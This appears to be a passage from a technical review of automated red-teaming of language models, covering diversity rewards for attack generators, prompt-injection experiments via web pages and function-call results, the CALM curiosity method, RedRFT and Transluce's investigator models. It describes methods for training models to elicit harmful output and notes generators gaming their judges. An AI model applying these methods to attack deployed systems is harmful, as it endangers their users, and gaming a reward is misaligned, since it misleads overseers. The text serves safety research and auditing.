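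$$P=Q(Q^TQ)^{-1}Q^T,\qquad \phi_{\mathrm{style}}(p)=\phi(p)-\phi(p)P.$$

The diversity of attack number T is then

$$R_{\mathrm{div}}=1-\max_{t<T}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_{\mathrm{style}}(p_t),\,\phi_{\mathrm{style}}(p_T)\big),$$

where sim is cosine similarity.

In a made-up example, embeddings have three numbers, and the first represents the goal. Two attacks have embeddings (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 9/10, so the simple reward would be 0.1. Removing the goal leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a similarity of 0, so the reward becomes 1.

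Real embeddings don't separate style from subject cleanly. The goal directions come from example attacks, which have their own style, so the projection removes some style along with the subject. It also removes more directions when the examples in the batch are more varied. The remainder, which Beutel and colleagues call style, is the part of an embedding that the examples in the batch can't account for.

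The raw reward tends to fall as a sequence gets longer, because with more earlier attempts, one of them is more likely to be close. To correct for this, they subtract the batch average μ, divide by the standard deviation s plus 0.1, and apply a sigmoid function:

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-5\,(R_{\mathrm{div}}-\mu)/(s+0.1)\big)}.$$

An attack of average diversity for its batch earns 0.5.

### What the generator can now see

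The novelty reward in Hong and colleagues' method depended on an archive that the generator didn't have access to. Here, the earlier attempts are in the generator's context, so a trained generator can use them to try something else immediately. The history is therefore part of what the policy observes rather than hidden state.

The batch still affects the reward without being visible. Its average and standard deviation change the size of the reward but not which of two attacks scores higher. The goal directions could change that ranking. This seems a minor problem compared with hiding the whole archive.

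A bigger limitation is that the record covers only one goal and starts empty each time, so a generator that used the same five styles in the same order for every goal would earn a high diversity reward on all of them.

Beutel and colleagues didn't train a generator with the same diversity reward but no access to its past attempts, so their results can't show how much seeing those attempts contributes. They did find that seeing them isn't enough. Generators trained on single attempts became no more diverse over a sequence of attempts at test time, even though the messages asked them for something different.

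### Results on prompt injection

The target in both experiments was GPT-4 Turbo. The generators were about the size of GPT-3.5 and had no safety training, which might have made them refuse. Beutel and colleagues trained a generator three times with each method. For prompt injection, they used 4,664 goals for training and 1,102 others for testing. The goals included adding a link or an image, repeating a phrase, answering an unrelated question and replying in a particular style. Training attacks appeared in web pages, and test attacks appeared in the results of function calls, which are requests that a model sends to other software.

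In the tests, the generator made ten attempts at each goal and always chose its most likely next token. Higher diversity values mean more varied attacks, and ± gives the spread over the three runs.

| Method | Success | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, one example | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Trained on single attempts | 0.32 ± 0.10 | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.15 |
| Trained on sequences, overall diversity reward | 0.42 ± 0.04 | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.14 |
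| Trained on sequences, style diversity reward | 0.35 ± 0.03 | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.06 |

Training increased success from 2% to between 32% and 42%, with little loss of overall diversity. Much of that diversity comes from the goals, since an attack that asks for a link differs from one that asks for a pirate accent. Style diversity fell in every trained version. Rewarding style diversity rather than overall diversity recovered some of the loss, raising style diversity from 0.50 to 0.62, but lowered success from 42% to 35%. With three runs and such large spreads, only the gain over the untrained generator is certain.

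The diversity scores also don't measure the repetition that the method was meant to prevent. Beutel and colleagues scored the attacks at each step together, then averaged over the ten steps. Each step has one attack per goal, so the scores compare attacks on different goals and can't show whether the generator repeats itself on the same goal. In the examples they print, the generator trained on single attempts wrote mostly the same attack at every step, yet its overall diversity is as high as the others'. The generators trained on sequences changed the wording between steps, especially with the style reward.

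The attacks' measured diversity also increased with each step, even after the fifth attempt, where training had stopped. This is evidence against a fixed list of styles, which would make all the attacks at a given step alike.

The same kind of yes/no question provided both the reward and the final success rate, so any consistent mistake by the judge could inflate the results.

### Results on unsafe content

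The second experiment used 5,000 training goals and 654 test goals from Anthropic's conversations. An attack counted as successful if the Moderation API gave the reply a score of at least 0.5 in any category. This general measure allowed a comparison with two other methods. One was ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarded only by the Moderation API and the length penalty. The other was Hong and colleagues' curiosity method, with its archive limited to the last ten batches.

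| Method | Success | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, one example | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.96 ± 0.05 | 0.02 ± 0.02 | 0.05 ± 0.07 |
| Curiosity rewards | 0.69 ± 0.42 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
| Trained on single attempts | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.31 ± 0.04 |
| Trained on sequences, overall diversity reward | 0.86 ± 0.09 | 0.15 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.14 |
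| Trained on sequences, style diversity reward | 0.79 ± 0.13 | 0.14 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.04 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning collapsed almost completely. The curiosity method's spread of 0.42 suggests that two of its runs did well and one mostly failed. Its attacks looked fairly uniform to the researchers, even though its diversity score was several times that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

The trade-off between style diversity and success is easier to see here. Leaving out the curiosity baseline, each step down the table from ordinary reinforcement learning to the full method adds style diversity and lowers success, by 17 percentage points in total. In their NeurIPS abstract, Beutel and colleagues write that training on sequences increases diversity "with only a marginal decrease in effectiveness". That fairly describes the drop from 89% to 86%, but it describes the drop to 79% with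 the style reward less well.

The success rate also depends on how success is defined. Beutel and colleagues checked how often each attack met the criterion for its own goal. The rate was 15% for the generator trained on single attempts and 3% for those trained on sequences, compared with 0% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 1% for the curiosity method. So in most cases the target wrote something that the Moderation API flagged but that did not meet the attack's goal.

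R_success averages its two scores, which probably explains much of this. An attack that triggers the Moderation API with certainty but ignores its goal still earns 0.5. Beutel and colleagues mention the option of multiplying the scores, which would have given that attack 0. But the untrained generator triggered the Moderation API only 1% of the time, so a reward that required both could have been too rare to learn from.

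In a further test with one run per version, the yes/no criteria added little diversity. Most of the improvement came from the term that kept the first attack close to its example, and without it the results resembled those of ordinary reinforcement learning. The long list of goals seems to have helped mainly by supplying varied examples for the attacks to stay close to.

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), which announced the work, describes listing kinds of illicit advice and training a generator to trick ChatGPT into giving each one. This was the intended design, but the 3% figure means an auditor can't assume that a generator with a long list of goals and a high success rate has covered the list. In the injection experiment, where the criterion was the only measure of success, the generator did learn to follow it.

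### Goals of a kind not seen in training

The test goals in both experiments came from the same sources as the training goals. Padmakumar and colleagues set a harder test by holding out whole kinds of goal. They took the goals from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. The 15 training goals were mostly about offensive content, such as insults, threats and slurs. The held-out goals were mostly about code and included malware, control codes that interfere with a user's terminal, and programs that import nonexistent software packages.

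NVIDIA's pipeline produces the instructions and a marking scheme of five yes/no questions from a description of the goal alone, so it also works for new goals. Garak's own *detectors*, which search replies for patterns such as code, scored only the held-out goals.

Success on the held-out goals rose by 8 to 17 percentage points, much less than on the training goals. Success on the training goals was highest after the third pass through the training data, but on some held-out goals it peaked earlier. Padmakumar and colleagues suspect that the generator was beginning to overfit to the training goals. Each result comes from one training run, so some of the variation could be due to chance.

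Padmakumar and colleagues first tried using garak's detectors as the reward, with one goal at a time. The malware detector only checks whether a reply contains code, because whether code is malicious depends on who runs it and why. The generator learned to ask vaguely for a security script, which often earned a full reward for harmless code. After switching to many goals and model-written marking schemes, the researchers found little of this behavior in the examples they inspected. They credit the detailed instructions and varied criteria, but they changed the goals, the instructions and the judge together, so any of these could be responsible.

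The detectors' mistakes affect the held-out results in both directions. Sometimes the target refused the malicious part of a request but wrote related code, which the detector counted as a success. The detector also missed some real code, particularly in Python, and didn't recognise PowerShell at all.

Padmakumar and colleagues' optional diversity reward compares each new attack with a fixed set written by the untrained model, rather than with a record of past attempts. A generator could therefore earn the full reward by writing the same attack every time, as long as that attack was unlike anything in the set.

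## CALM: auditing a model through its public interface

Zheng and colleagues designed CALM, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, for an outside auditor who sees only the target's answers. It gives the generator a novelty bonus for each token, whereas most of the diversity rewards described so far compare finished prompts.

The researchers tested CALM on GPT-2, Dolly-2-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Anyone can download these models, so the researchers simulated an audit of a real service by ignoring the weights. The experiments show that training works with answers alone, but they don't show how well the method works with safeguards or restrictions a provider may add, such as a hidden system prompt, message filters or a query limit.

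### Names and toxic completions

Zheng and colleagues took both of their auditing tasks from Jones and colleagues' work on gradient search. In the first, the generator tries to make the target produce a name from a fixed set. With x for the prompt and y for the answer, the reward is

$$r_{\mathrm{name}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ contains any name in the set}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

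In the examples Zheng and colleagues give, the names belong to US senators. The generator's instruction names a state's two senators and tells it to ask questions about that fact. The generator then writes a short prompt, which the target continues.

Naming a senator is harmless, but the task stands in for a search for any specific text that might worry an auditor. Zheng and colleagues have in mind invented statements about politically sensitive people.

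In the second task, the generator tries to get a toxic statement about a public figure out of a harmless opening. The instruction is just a senator's name. The generator adds a few words after it, and the target continues the combined text. The reward is

$$r_{\mathrm{toxic}}(x,y)=\mathrm{NonToxic}(x)\ \text{and}\ \mathrm{Toxic}(y).$$

Without the condition on the prompt, the generator could earn the reward by writing an insult for the target to continue in the same style.

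### The training loop

The full objective has three parts:

$$\max_\pi\ J_A+\lambda_I J_I-\lambda_{KL}J_{KL}.$$

J_A is the average auditing reward, J_I measures the novelty of the generator's tokens, and J_KL is the familiar divergence from the reference model. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The generator reads an instruction, such as a senator's name, and writes a short prompt.
2. The target continues the prompt, and the judge scores the result 0 or 1.
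3. Two auxiliary networks give each token in the prompt a novelty bonus.
4. Generalized advantage estimation turns the final score and the bonuses into an advantage for each token.
5. PPO updates the generator, and the value function trains on the new rewards.

The generator is GPT-2. Zheng and colleagues trained only the two transformer blocks closest to its output so that training could run on a single graphics processor. They call the process partially observable, but this doesn't change these steps.

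Rewarding every token is most useful before the first success, when the judge's score is 0 for every prompt. The bonus still varies from token to token, so the generator keeps changing what it writes and may find a prompt that works. It may also just learn to write unusual prompts, as with Hong and colleagues' novelty rewards.

### Deriving the bonus

To decide which tokens are novel, CALM compares two distributions. P(h) is how often the current generator writes the token with embedding h. The *policy cover* ρ(h) is a weighted average of the token distributions of all the generator's earlier versions, so it records what the generator has written over the whole of training. The novelty objective is

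$$J_I=\sum_h\sqrt{\frac{P(h)}{\rho(h)}}.$$

It increases when the generator writes more of the tokens it has rarely used. Zheng and colleagues credit it to *PC-PG* (Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues, 2020), where the policy cover is a collection of learned policies. *MADE* (Zhang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2021), a paper on exploration, also includes the square-root formula and presents it as its own new objective.

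PPO can't maximise J_I directly. It maximises an average reward, which has the form Σ P(h)b(h) with a fixed bonus b(h) for each token, and the square root doesn't fit that form. The Frank–Wolfe algorithm gets round this by replacing a curved objective with a straight-line approximation at the current point, taking a step towards the maximum of that approximation, and repeating. The slope of the line in the direction of each token becomes that token's bonus. Differentiating one term of the sum with respect to P(h), while holding ρ(h) fixed, gives

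$$b(h)=\frac{\partial}{\partial P(h)}\sqrt{\frac{P(h)}{\rho(h)}}=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{P(h)\,\rho(h)}}.$$

Zheng and colleagues leave out the factor of 1/2, which Zhang and colleagues keep. This is harmless because λ_I rescales the bonus anyway.

The table shows the bonus, without the 1/2, for four invented tokens.

| Token | Share of all past tokens (ρ) | Share of current tokens (P) | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
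| Common throughout | 4% | 4% | 25 |
| Once common, now rare | 4% | 0.04% | 250 |
| Once rare, now common | 0.04% | 4% | 250 |
| Rare throughout | 0.04% | 0.04% | 2,500 |

A bonus based only on past records would be the same for the first two tokens. Including P makes the second token's bonus ten times as large, which encourages the generator to return to tokens it has stopped using. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this helps when an agent abandons a promising region too early or forgets what it learned there, two common problems in exploration. A red-teaming generator could benefit in the same way if it gave up on a word before finding a prompt in which that word worked.

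If nothing opposed the bonus, it would push the generator towards using every token equally often. For a fixed record, J_I is largest when P(h) is proportional to 1/ρ(h). If three tokens make up 60%, 30% and 10% of everything written so far, the generator would maximise J_I by writing them 11%, 22% and 67% of the time. As these choices enter the record, the shares even out, and the best proportions move towards equal. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, many of them fragments of words, so writing them all equally often would produce gibberish. The KL penalty and the auditing reward have to prevent this, and Zheng and colleagues don't report the weight of the KL penalty.

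### Estimating novelty with random networks

Zheng and colleagues consider P and ρ too hard to estimate directly, so they use *random network distillation*. A network g with fixed random weights turns each token embedding into a list of arbitrary numbers. A second network, ψ, learns to reproduce those numbers for the tokens that the generator has written. Its predictions are accurate for tokens it has seen many times, but the error stays large for a token that it has hardly seen and that doesn't resemble the common ones. The error can therefore serve as a rough measure of how unfamiliar a token is.

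CALM uses two such pairs of networks and multiplies their errors:

$$\hat b(h)=\|\psi_1(h)-g_1(h)\|\;\|\psi_2(h)-g_2(h)\|.$$

The first predictor, ψ₁, keeps everything it learns throughout training. Its error is large for tokens that the generator has rarely written since training began, so this error stands in for 1/√ρ. The training program resets the second predictor, ψ₂, to new starting weights at every update, so ψ₂ learns only from recent prompts. Its error is large for tokens that are rare in those prompts, so this error stands in for 1/√P. Each error only has to fall as a token becomes more familiar, and doesn't have to equal the inverse square root.

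ψ₂ has to train on some tokens between being reset and being used, because otherwise the second error would be unrelated to how often a token occurs. The published algorithm has no step for training either predictor, so it is unclear whether ψ₂ learns from the batch it scores or from the one before.

CALM may also not need these networks. In their smallest test environments, Zhang and colleagues used counts instead. They kept one store of all past steps and another of recent steps, and made the bonus proportional to 1/√(NB), where N and B are the counts in the two stores. They used a random network only for environments with too many states to count. Counting single tokens is feasible, since 50,000 running totals take almost no memory. The networks can generalise, however. If the generator has written one spelling of a word many times, a predictor may also be accurate for other spellings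 with similar embeddings, while a counter would treat each as new. Zheng and colleagues didn't compare the networks with counting.

The bonus probably fades during training. Zheng and colleagues don't train the embedding layer, so ψ₁ keeps receiving the same fixed set of embeddings and can eventually learn most of them, after which its error is small for nearly every token. A fading bonus is reasonable if the aim is to help the generator find its first successes, but it does little to prevent repetition later.

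In more recent work on random networks, *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) trains a separate predictor for each of several layers of a language model, using the model's internal activations at that layer as input. In preliminary tests, several intermediate layers gave a clearer signal than the last layer alone. Activations depend on the preceding text, so a familiar word in an unfamiliar sentence can count as new, whereas CALM uses token embeddings, which are the same wherever the token appears. The 2026 experiments are about mathematical reasoning, and nobody seems to have tried using activations this way in red-teaming.

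### Results on four targets

Zheng and colleagues compared CALM with reinforcement learning without a bonus and, on the toxic task, with the curiosity method of Hong and colleagues.

On the name task, both CALM and plain reinforcement learning approached the maximum reward for all four targets. Zheng and colleagues emphasise a difference in coverage, which they measure as the number of different names the target produced. CALM's coverage varied less, especially on Llama-3-8B, and from this they infer that its coverage was better overall. Lower variance is useful to an auditor, who may be able to do only one run, but it doesn't show that average coverage was higher.

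GPT-2 also learned the name task without any curiosity bonus, which weakens another of their claims. They find it surprising that a model as small as GPT-2 can uncover unwanted behaviour in Llama-3-8B, and they attribute this to curiosity-driven exploration.

In a further test on Llama-3-8B, Zheng and colleagues raised the bonus weight λ_I from 10 to 100. The number of names covered rose quickly and then kept growing slowly, while the entropy of the distribution started high and gradually fell. They describe this as a balance between exploring and concentrating on what works. The same pattern could equally come from a generator that is narrowing, because a count of names ignores how often each one appears. For example, 100 equally common names have an entropy of ln 100, or about 4.6. If one name instead makes up 90% of the total and the other 99 share the rest equally, the count is still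 100, but the entropy is about 0.8, roughly that of two equally common names. The entropy in their experiment may not have fallen that far.

The methods differed more clearly on the toxic task, where CALM did best on all four targets. Zheng and colleagues report that it beat the other methods by "over 35% and 50%" on GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B, but they give no margin for the other two targets. On Llama-3-8B, CALM reached a success rate of 50% after about 10,000 queries and more than 80% after about 15,000.

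They don't say whether the margins are percentage points or relative increases. If CALM's rate on Llama-3-8B was just over 80%, a margin of 50 percentage points would put the best competitor near 30%, while a relative increase of 50% would put it near 53%. CALM looks clearly better in either case.

Hong and colleagues' novelty reward did worse here than plain reinforcement learning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a bonus for each token is critical. That may explain the result, but they adapted the older method to a new task, and its results depend heavily on the novelty weights. The comparison also covers only success, with no measure of diversity reported for the toxic task, although diverse prompts are one of the method's aims.

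### A word list as the judge

The success rates on the toxic task come from a judge that only checks whether a text contains any word from a public list of obscene and offensive words. The same list supplied the reward during training, and no second judge checked the results.

Zheng and colleagues chose a list because it is transparent and, in their view, harder to exploit than a neural classifier. They argue that classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which someone rewords a toxic sentence so that the classifier misses it. They say the list follows well-established criteria from earlier research, but the only support in their appendix is that it had more than 2,900 stars on GitHub.

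The argument for transparency is sound because an auditor can see exactly which word produced each reward. A word list would probably also have avoided many of the false alarms among Hong and colleagues' 196 flagged replies.

A judge can miss disguised toxicity, but a generator trained on the judge's score is rewarded for finding the opposite mistake, a harmless answer that the judge counts as toxic. A word list makes many of these mistakes because it can't distinguish a slur from a news report that contains the same word. It also misses damaging falsehoods in ordinary language, such as an invented claim that a senator took bribes.

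The four examples that Zheng and colleagues print for this task show that the judge catches serious failures but also flags text that isn't abusive. In each example, the generator's words connect the senator with an accusation, a conviction or a prison term, and the target goes on to mention rape, sexual assault or sexual harassment. Three of the targets make false and seriously defamatory statements about a real person, which a developer would want to know about. The fourth, Llama-3-8B, describes the senator as someone who has spoken out against sexual harassment. This confuses the senator with somebody else but contains no abuse, and it presumably counted as toxic because of the word "sexual" or something similar.

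The prompts pass the non-toxic test because they contain no listed word, but some already state that the senator has a criminal conviction, so the target only has to name a crime. Naming one is still a failure, since a careful model would question the premise, but it is less alarming than defaming someone in response to a neutral opening.

Four examples are too few to tell how typical either pattern is. If most of the successes on Llama-3-8B have the same form, an 80% success rate could reflect a single weakness, as the questions about invisibility did for Gopher.

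### Names copied from the instruction

The name task has a different problem. The generator's instruction contains the names of two senators, so the generator can copy one into its prompt, and the target may then repeat it. The reward depends only on the target's answer, so a repeated name would earn the full reward even though the prompt supplied it.

Copying could be even easier because, in the printed examples, the target's output repeats the prompt before continuing it. Zheng and colleagues don't say whether the judge ignores the repeated prompt. If it doesn't, a copied name would succeed whatever the target wrote.

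The examples contain some copying, but they don't show that copying is what earned the reward.

| Target | Senator named in the prompt | Senator named in the continuation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | John McCain, who wasn't in the instruction | Lindsey Graham |
| Dolly-2-7B | Thomas Carper, copied from the instruction | Mark Warner |
| Llama-2-7B | Nobody | John Boozman, who was in the instruction |
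| Llama-3-8B | John Hickenlooper's surname, copied from the instruction | John Hickenlooper |

In the first three cases, the target produced a name that wasn't in the prompt. Only Llama-3-8B repeated the name in its prompt. The Llama-2-7B example is the most convincing, because the prompt mentioned Arkansas but neither of its senators. Still, an auditor could get the same result by asking who represents Arkansas. Counting only names that are absent from the prompt would show how much of the success rate comes from copying, and the first three cases would still count.

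Zheng and colleagues also list factual errors in the answers, such as a target that named a senator from Wisconsin as a senator for South Dakota. These errors are more interesting to an auditor than the names, but the reward was the same for true and false sentences about a senator, so training did not encourage the generator to look for mistakes. One entry in the list is an opinion about two senators that Zheng and colleagues reject as inconsistent with mainstream views. Another is outdated rather than invented, since it names a Kansas senator who left office in 2021 and would have been correct when GPT-2 came out in 2019.

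### Rare tokens and new failures

Several of the prompts for the name task are hard to read. The one for Llama-2-7B contains the string "senatorialiolichacophholder", and the one for Dolly-2-7B is a sequence of unrelated words. A user would be unlikely to type either one. The prompts for the toxic task read much more like sentences from a news report.

The token bonus may be part of the reason. If one token makes up 1% of both past and current text and another makes up 0.002%, the exact formula gives the rarer one a bonus 500 times as large. A nonsense string made of rare fragments gets several such bonuses. The network errors are less extreme than the formula's values, so the real difference is probably smaller, but the incentive still favors rare tokens.

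A bonus for unfamiliar places makes more sense in the environments Zhang and colleagues designed it for. In one of their tests, an agent must search rooms for a key and then use it to open a door. Reaching a new room is progress there, and their method solved such tasks with two to five times fewer samples than the next best method. In a prompt, a new token can be progress, but it can also be a misspelling, an unusual surname or padding.

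A prompt can also express a new idea without new words. A generator that has been writing about criminal convictions could switch to rumours about a senator's health, using only common words. That would reveal a different weakness in the target but earn hardly any bonus. The bonus also doesn't account for word order, so it can't distinguish "the senator accused the journalist" from "the journalist accused the senator". Zhang and colleagues warn that their method depends on the state representation, and suggest that a more compact one would make exploration more efficient. For red-teaming, a useful representation would have to put prompts that exploit the same weakness close together, whatever words they use.

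### Later tests and other kinds of access

RedRFT, a benchmark that Zheng and colleagues published later in 2025, is the closest thing to a replication. It compares CALM with four other methods, including Hong and colleagues' method and plain reinforcement learning, all using the same PPO code. GPT-2 is again the generator. The targets are GPT-2, which continues film reviews, and an instruction-following version of GPT-2. Each run used 50,000 queries, and the researchers ran every setting with three random seeds.

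CALM's large lead did not reappear, and it performed comparably to methods that reward the novelty of whole prompts. It found successful prompts faster than DiveR-CT, which compares each prompt with its nearest neighbours among earlier prompts, but its prompts were less diverse. Both methods balanced toxicity and diversity better than plain reinforcement learning did. Zheng and colleagues conclude that bonuses given while a prompt is being written are promising for difficult tasks, a more modest claim than calling them critical.

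RedRFT isn't an exact repetition, however, because it changes several parts of CALM:

- **What counts as novel.** The bonus depends on an embedding of all the text so far rather than of a single token. This fixes the problem with word order.
- **How the program estimates novelty.** It measures the distance to the nearest earlier texts instead of using random networks.
- **What the generator may write.** A constraint penalises gibberish, which the original method didn't do.
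- **Who judges.** Neural hate-speech classifiers replace the word list, although Zheng and colleagues had earlier rejected such classifiers as too easy to exploit.

The tasks also differ, so the original margins could still be right for toxic completions about senators. But someone choosing a method for a new audit would have no strong reason to expect CALM to do best. The constraint on gibberish could also account for some of CALM's advantage over Hong and colleagues' method, which had only a fixed-weight penalty for gibberish. Zheng and colleagues found that methods with the constraint generally did better.

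No method scored above 0.5 on the benchmark's combined measure of toxicity and diversity, which Zheng and colleagues take as a sign of much room for improvement. The score is hard to interpret because the diversity part is the logarithm of a distance and has no natural maximum of 1. All the target models were versions of GPT-2, which the researchers acknowledge is the benchmark's main limitation.

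Other researchers also treat auditing as a series of decisions but don't limit the auditor to public access. *Value Probes* (2026) builds on Petri, an auditing system in which a language model holds long conversations with the target and chooses which ones to continue based only on their text. The 2026 method also uses the target's internal activations. A *probe*, a simple predictor trained on those activations, estimates how promising each conversation is. A search procedure keeps several conversations open and continues the ones with the best estimates. The probes and the search each made audits more successful, and combining them also helped. Researchers can train the probes in advance on data from smaller models.

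CALM's value function also predicts how well a prompt will turn out, but it uses only the generator's text. If the target's activations contain early signs of a failure, an auditor who can read them doesn't have to wait for the target's answer. An outside auditor of a closed model could do this only if the provider ran the probes for them or gave them access to the activations.

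## Investigator models for rare behaviours

CALM's generator needed some of its prompts to succeed before the judge's score could teach it anything. Some failures are too rare for that. If a target shows a behaviour once in a million replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 samples is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}\approx 0.01.$$

If a model shows a behaviour in one of every million responses, an auditor would need about three million samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. With GRPO and groups of 64 prompts, only about one group in 16,000 would provide any training signal. Yet a service that answers a billion requests would show the behaviour about 1,000 times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can look safe in a small beta test and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

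Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, and its co-authors have trained generators, which they call *investigators*, to take a description of a rare behaviour and write a prompt intended to make the target show it. The name also covers models without this training, such as the off-the-shelf Claude Haiku 4.5 with a set of tools in *AuditBench* (2026). Because prompts rarely succeed, Transluce's methods use the target's token probabilities, which give information even about replies too unlikely to appear in a sample.

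### Rewarding the probability of a fixed reply

*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025) starts with the case where the behaviour is one exact piece of text, y. The reward for a prompt x is log p(y|x), the log-probability that the target model replies with y. Suppose this is −55 for one prompt and −40 for another. Sampling would almost never produce y from either prompt, so a judge scoring the sampled replies would give both 0. The log-probabilities still show that the second prompt is better, so the generator can learn from the difference.

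The full objective also rewards fluency and diversity:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi(\cdot|y)}\big[\log p(y|x)+\beta_2\log p(x)-\beta_1\log\pi(x|y)\big].$$

The middle term favours prompts that the target model itself considers likely text, and the last is an entropy bonus. The same argument as for the KL-penalised objective gives the optimum:

$$\pi^*(x|y)\ \propto\ p(y|x)^{1/\beta_1}\,p(x)^{\beta_2/\beta_1}.$$

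When both weights are 1, this is Bayes' rule. The ideal generator then writes each prompt as often as it would come before y in text written by the target model. Li and colleagues used β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.1 in their experiments on web text, which makes the exponents about 1.7 and 0.17. Success therefore counts for more than under Bayes' rule, and fluency for much less.

Training has three stages:

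1. The first stage is supervised. It is easy to get a reply from a prompt and hard to get a prompt from a reply, so Li and colleagues ran the easy direction to collect data for the hard one. They had the target, Llama-3.1 8B, continue a million openings taken from web pages. Then they fine-tuned a copy of the same model to predict the opening from the continuation.
2. The second stage uses preferences. The generator writes several prompts for the same y, and the program computes p(y|x) for each. In each pair, the prompt with the higher probability is the winner. No person gives an opinion, and the target doesn't have to write anything.
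3. The third stage repeats the second with a penalty for prompts that earlier generators would have written.

The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which maximises

$$\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(x^+|y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^+|y)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x^-|y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^-|y)}\right),$$

where x⁺ is the winner, x⁻ the loser and σ the sigmoid function. This makes the winner more likely relative to the loser, measured against the reference model. Li and colleagues call the whole pipeline reinforcement learning because DPO approximately solves the KL-penalised objective, although none of the stages uses a policy gradient.

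They ran DPO for several rounds, each time using the latest generator as the reference model. If every round reached its optimum, n rounds would have the same effect as one round with β divided by n, so 15 rounds would make the penalty 15 times weaker. This fits their results, in which success rose over the rounds and could then drop sharply, with the generator writing gibberish.

DPO also made some generators collapse into mainly asking the target to repeat y, which elicits y but reveals little. The third stage counters this by adding −λ log π̄(x|y) to the reward, where π̄ is the average of the earlier generators. Li and colleagues derive this penalty from the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which CALM also uses. Later generators found other approaches, such as opening with a list of topics or a table of facts that leads naturally to y.

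The table shows the results on 4,096 pieces of web text. The scores are log-probabilities, so values closer to zero are better.

| Generator | Average score | Best score among several prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| After DPO | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Four generators combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

The combined generators produce worse prompts on average than the DPO generator alone, but their best prompts are better. That suits an auditor who needs only one working prompt for each behaviour.

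### From one reply to a described behaviour

Most behaviours can appear in many different replies. For these, Li and colleagues gave the judge a question about the reply, such as whether it supports the claim that matadors wave red capes because the colour angers bulls, and the answer they wanted. They trained one model to write a reply that the judge would accept, and a second to find a prompt that would elicit that reply.

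In a test on ordinary chatbot conversations, going through a specific reply worked better than training the generator directly on the judge's score. Direct training gave an average log-score of −1.13, no better than the supervised model. The two-step method reached −0.70, slightly better than the −0.77 of the prompts that had originally produced the behaviours.

In the main tests, the generator had 25 attempts at each case.

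| What the target had to produce | Cases | Supervised | After DPO | All generators combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact harmful sentence | 574 | 2.6% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Help with a harmful request | 50 | 42% | 98% | 98% |
| A common misconception | 3,600 | 81.7% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| Signs of a psychological disorder | 3,804 | 75.5% | 80.6% | 80.7% |

Preference training helped most with exact sentences, and it also helped a lot with harmful requests. It added only a few points on the last two tasks because the supervised generator already succeeded most of the time. Allowing 25 attempts also raises the success rates considerably. If all the misconceptions were equally easy to produce and the attempts were independent, each prompt would need to work only 7% of the time to reach an 85% success rate.

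Checking whether the target produced an exact sentence needs no judge model, but the other results depend on one. For misconceptions and disorders, the judge was Llama-3.1 8B-Instruct, the same small model as the target. For harmful requests, it was GPT-4, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this test produces some false positives. They also had to add a judge to the training reward for harmful requests, because the original reward was based only on an agreeable opening sentence, which doesn't guarantee that anything harmful follows.

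The prompts are more realistic than those from gradient search. They are short and mostly in ordinary language, though some from the later generators contain misspellings and repeat a phrase several times. For the harmful tasks, the supervised stage used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots that may include attacks written by people. When Li and colleagues replaced it with UltraChat, an entirely synthetic collection, the generator still succeeded on all 50 requests against Llama-3.1 8B. But its prompts' success rate fell from 26% to 0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 16% to 8% on GPT-4o, or from 28% to 0% on GPT-4o when the attack was in the system prompt. The attacks that worked on other companies' models therefore seem to depend heavily on human examples.

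### Bounding the probability of a behaviour

Aiming for one specific reply is restrictive because the target model might show the behaviour in thousands of other ways. In *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models*, Transluce averaged over many replies instead. The propensity bound (PRBO) is a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's replies fit a description, according to *3b1b Talent*, a 3Blue1Brown recruiting page that summarises the work. Transluce used this bound to guide generators trained by reinforcement learning. Chowdhury (2025), who worked on both projects, calls it a variational lower bound.

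Let s(y) be the judge's probability, between 0 and 1, that reply y shows the behaviour. The behaviour's probability under prompt x is

$$P(x)=\sum_y p(y|x)\,s(y).$$

Now take a second model q that shows the behaviour much more often. It could be a modified copy of the target. If q can write every reply that counts, multiplying and dividing by q(y|x) gives

$$P(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{p(y|x)\,s(y)}{q(y|x)}\right].$$

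Jensen's inequality says that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

$$\log P(x)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log s(y)+\log p(y|x)-\log q(y|x)\big].$$

The program samples replies from q, has the judge score them, and corrects for how much less likely the original target was than q to write them. If q misses some of the replies that count, the right-hand side only gets smaller, so the bound still holds.

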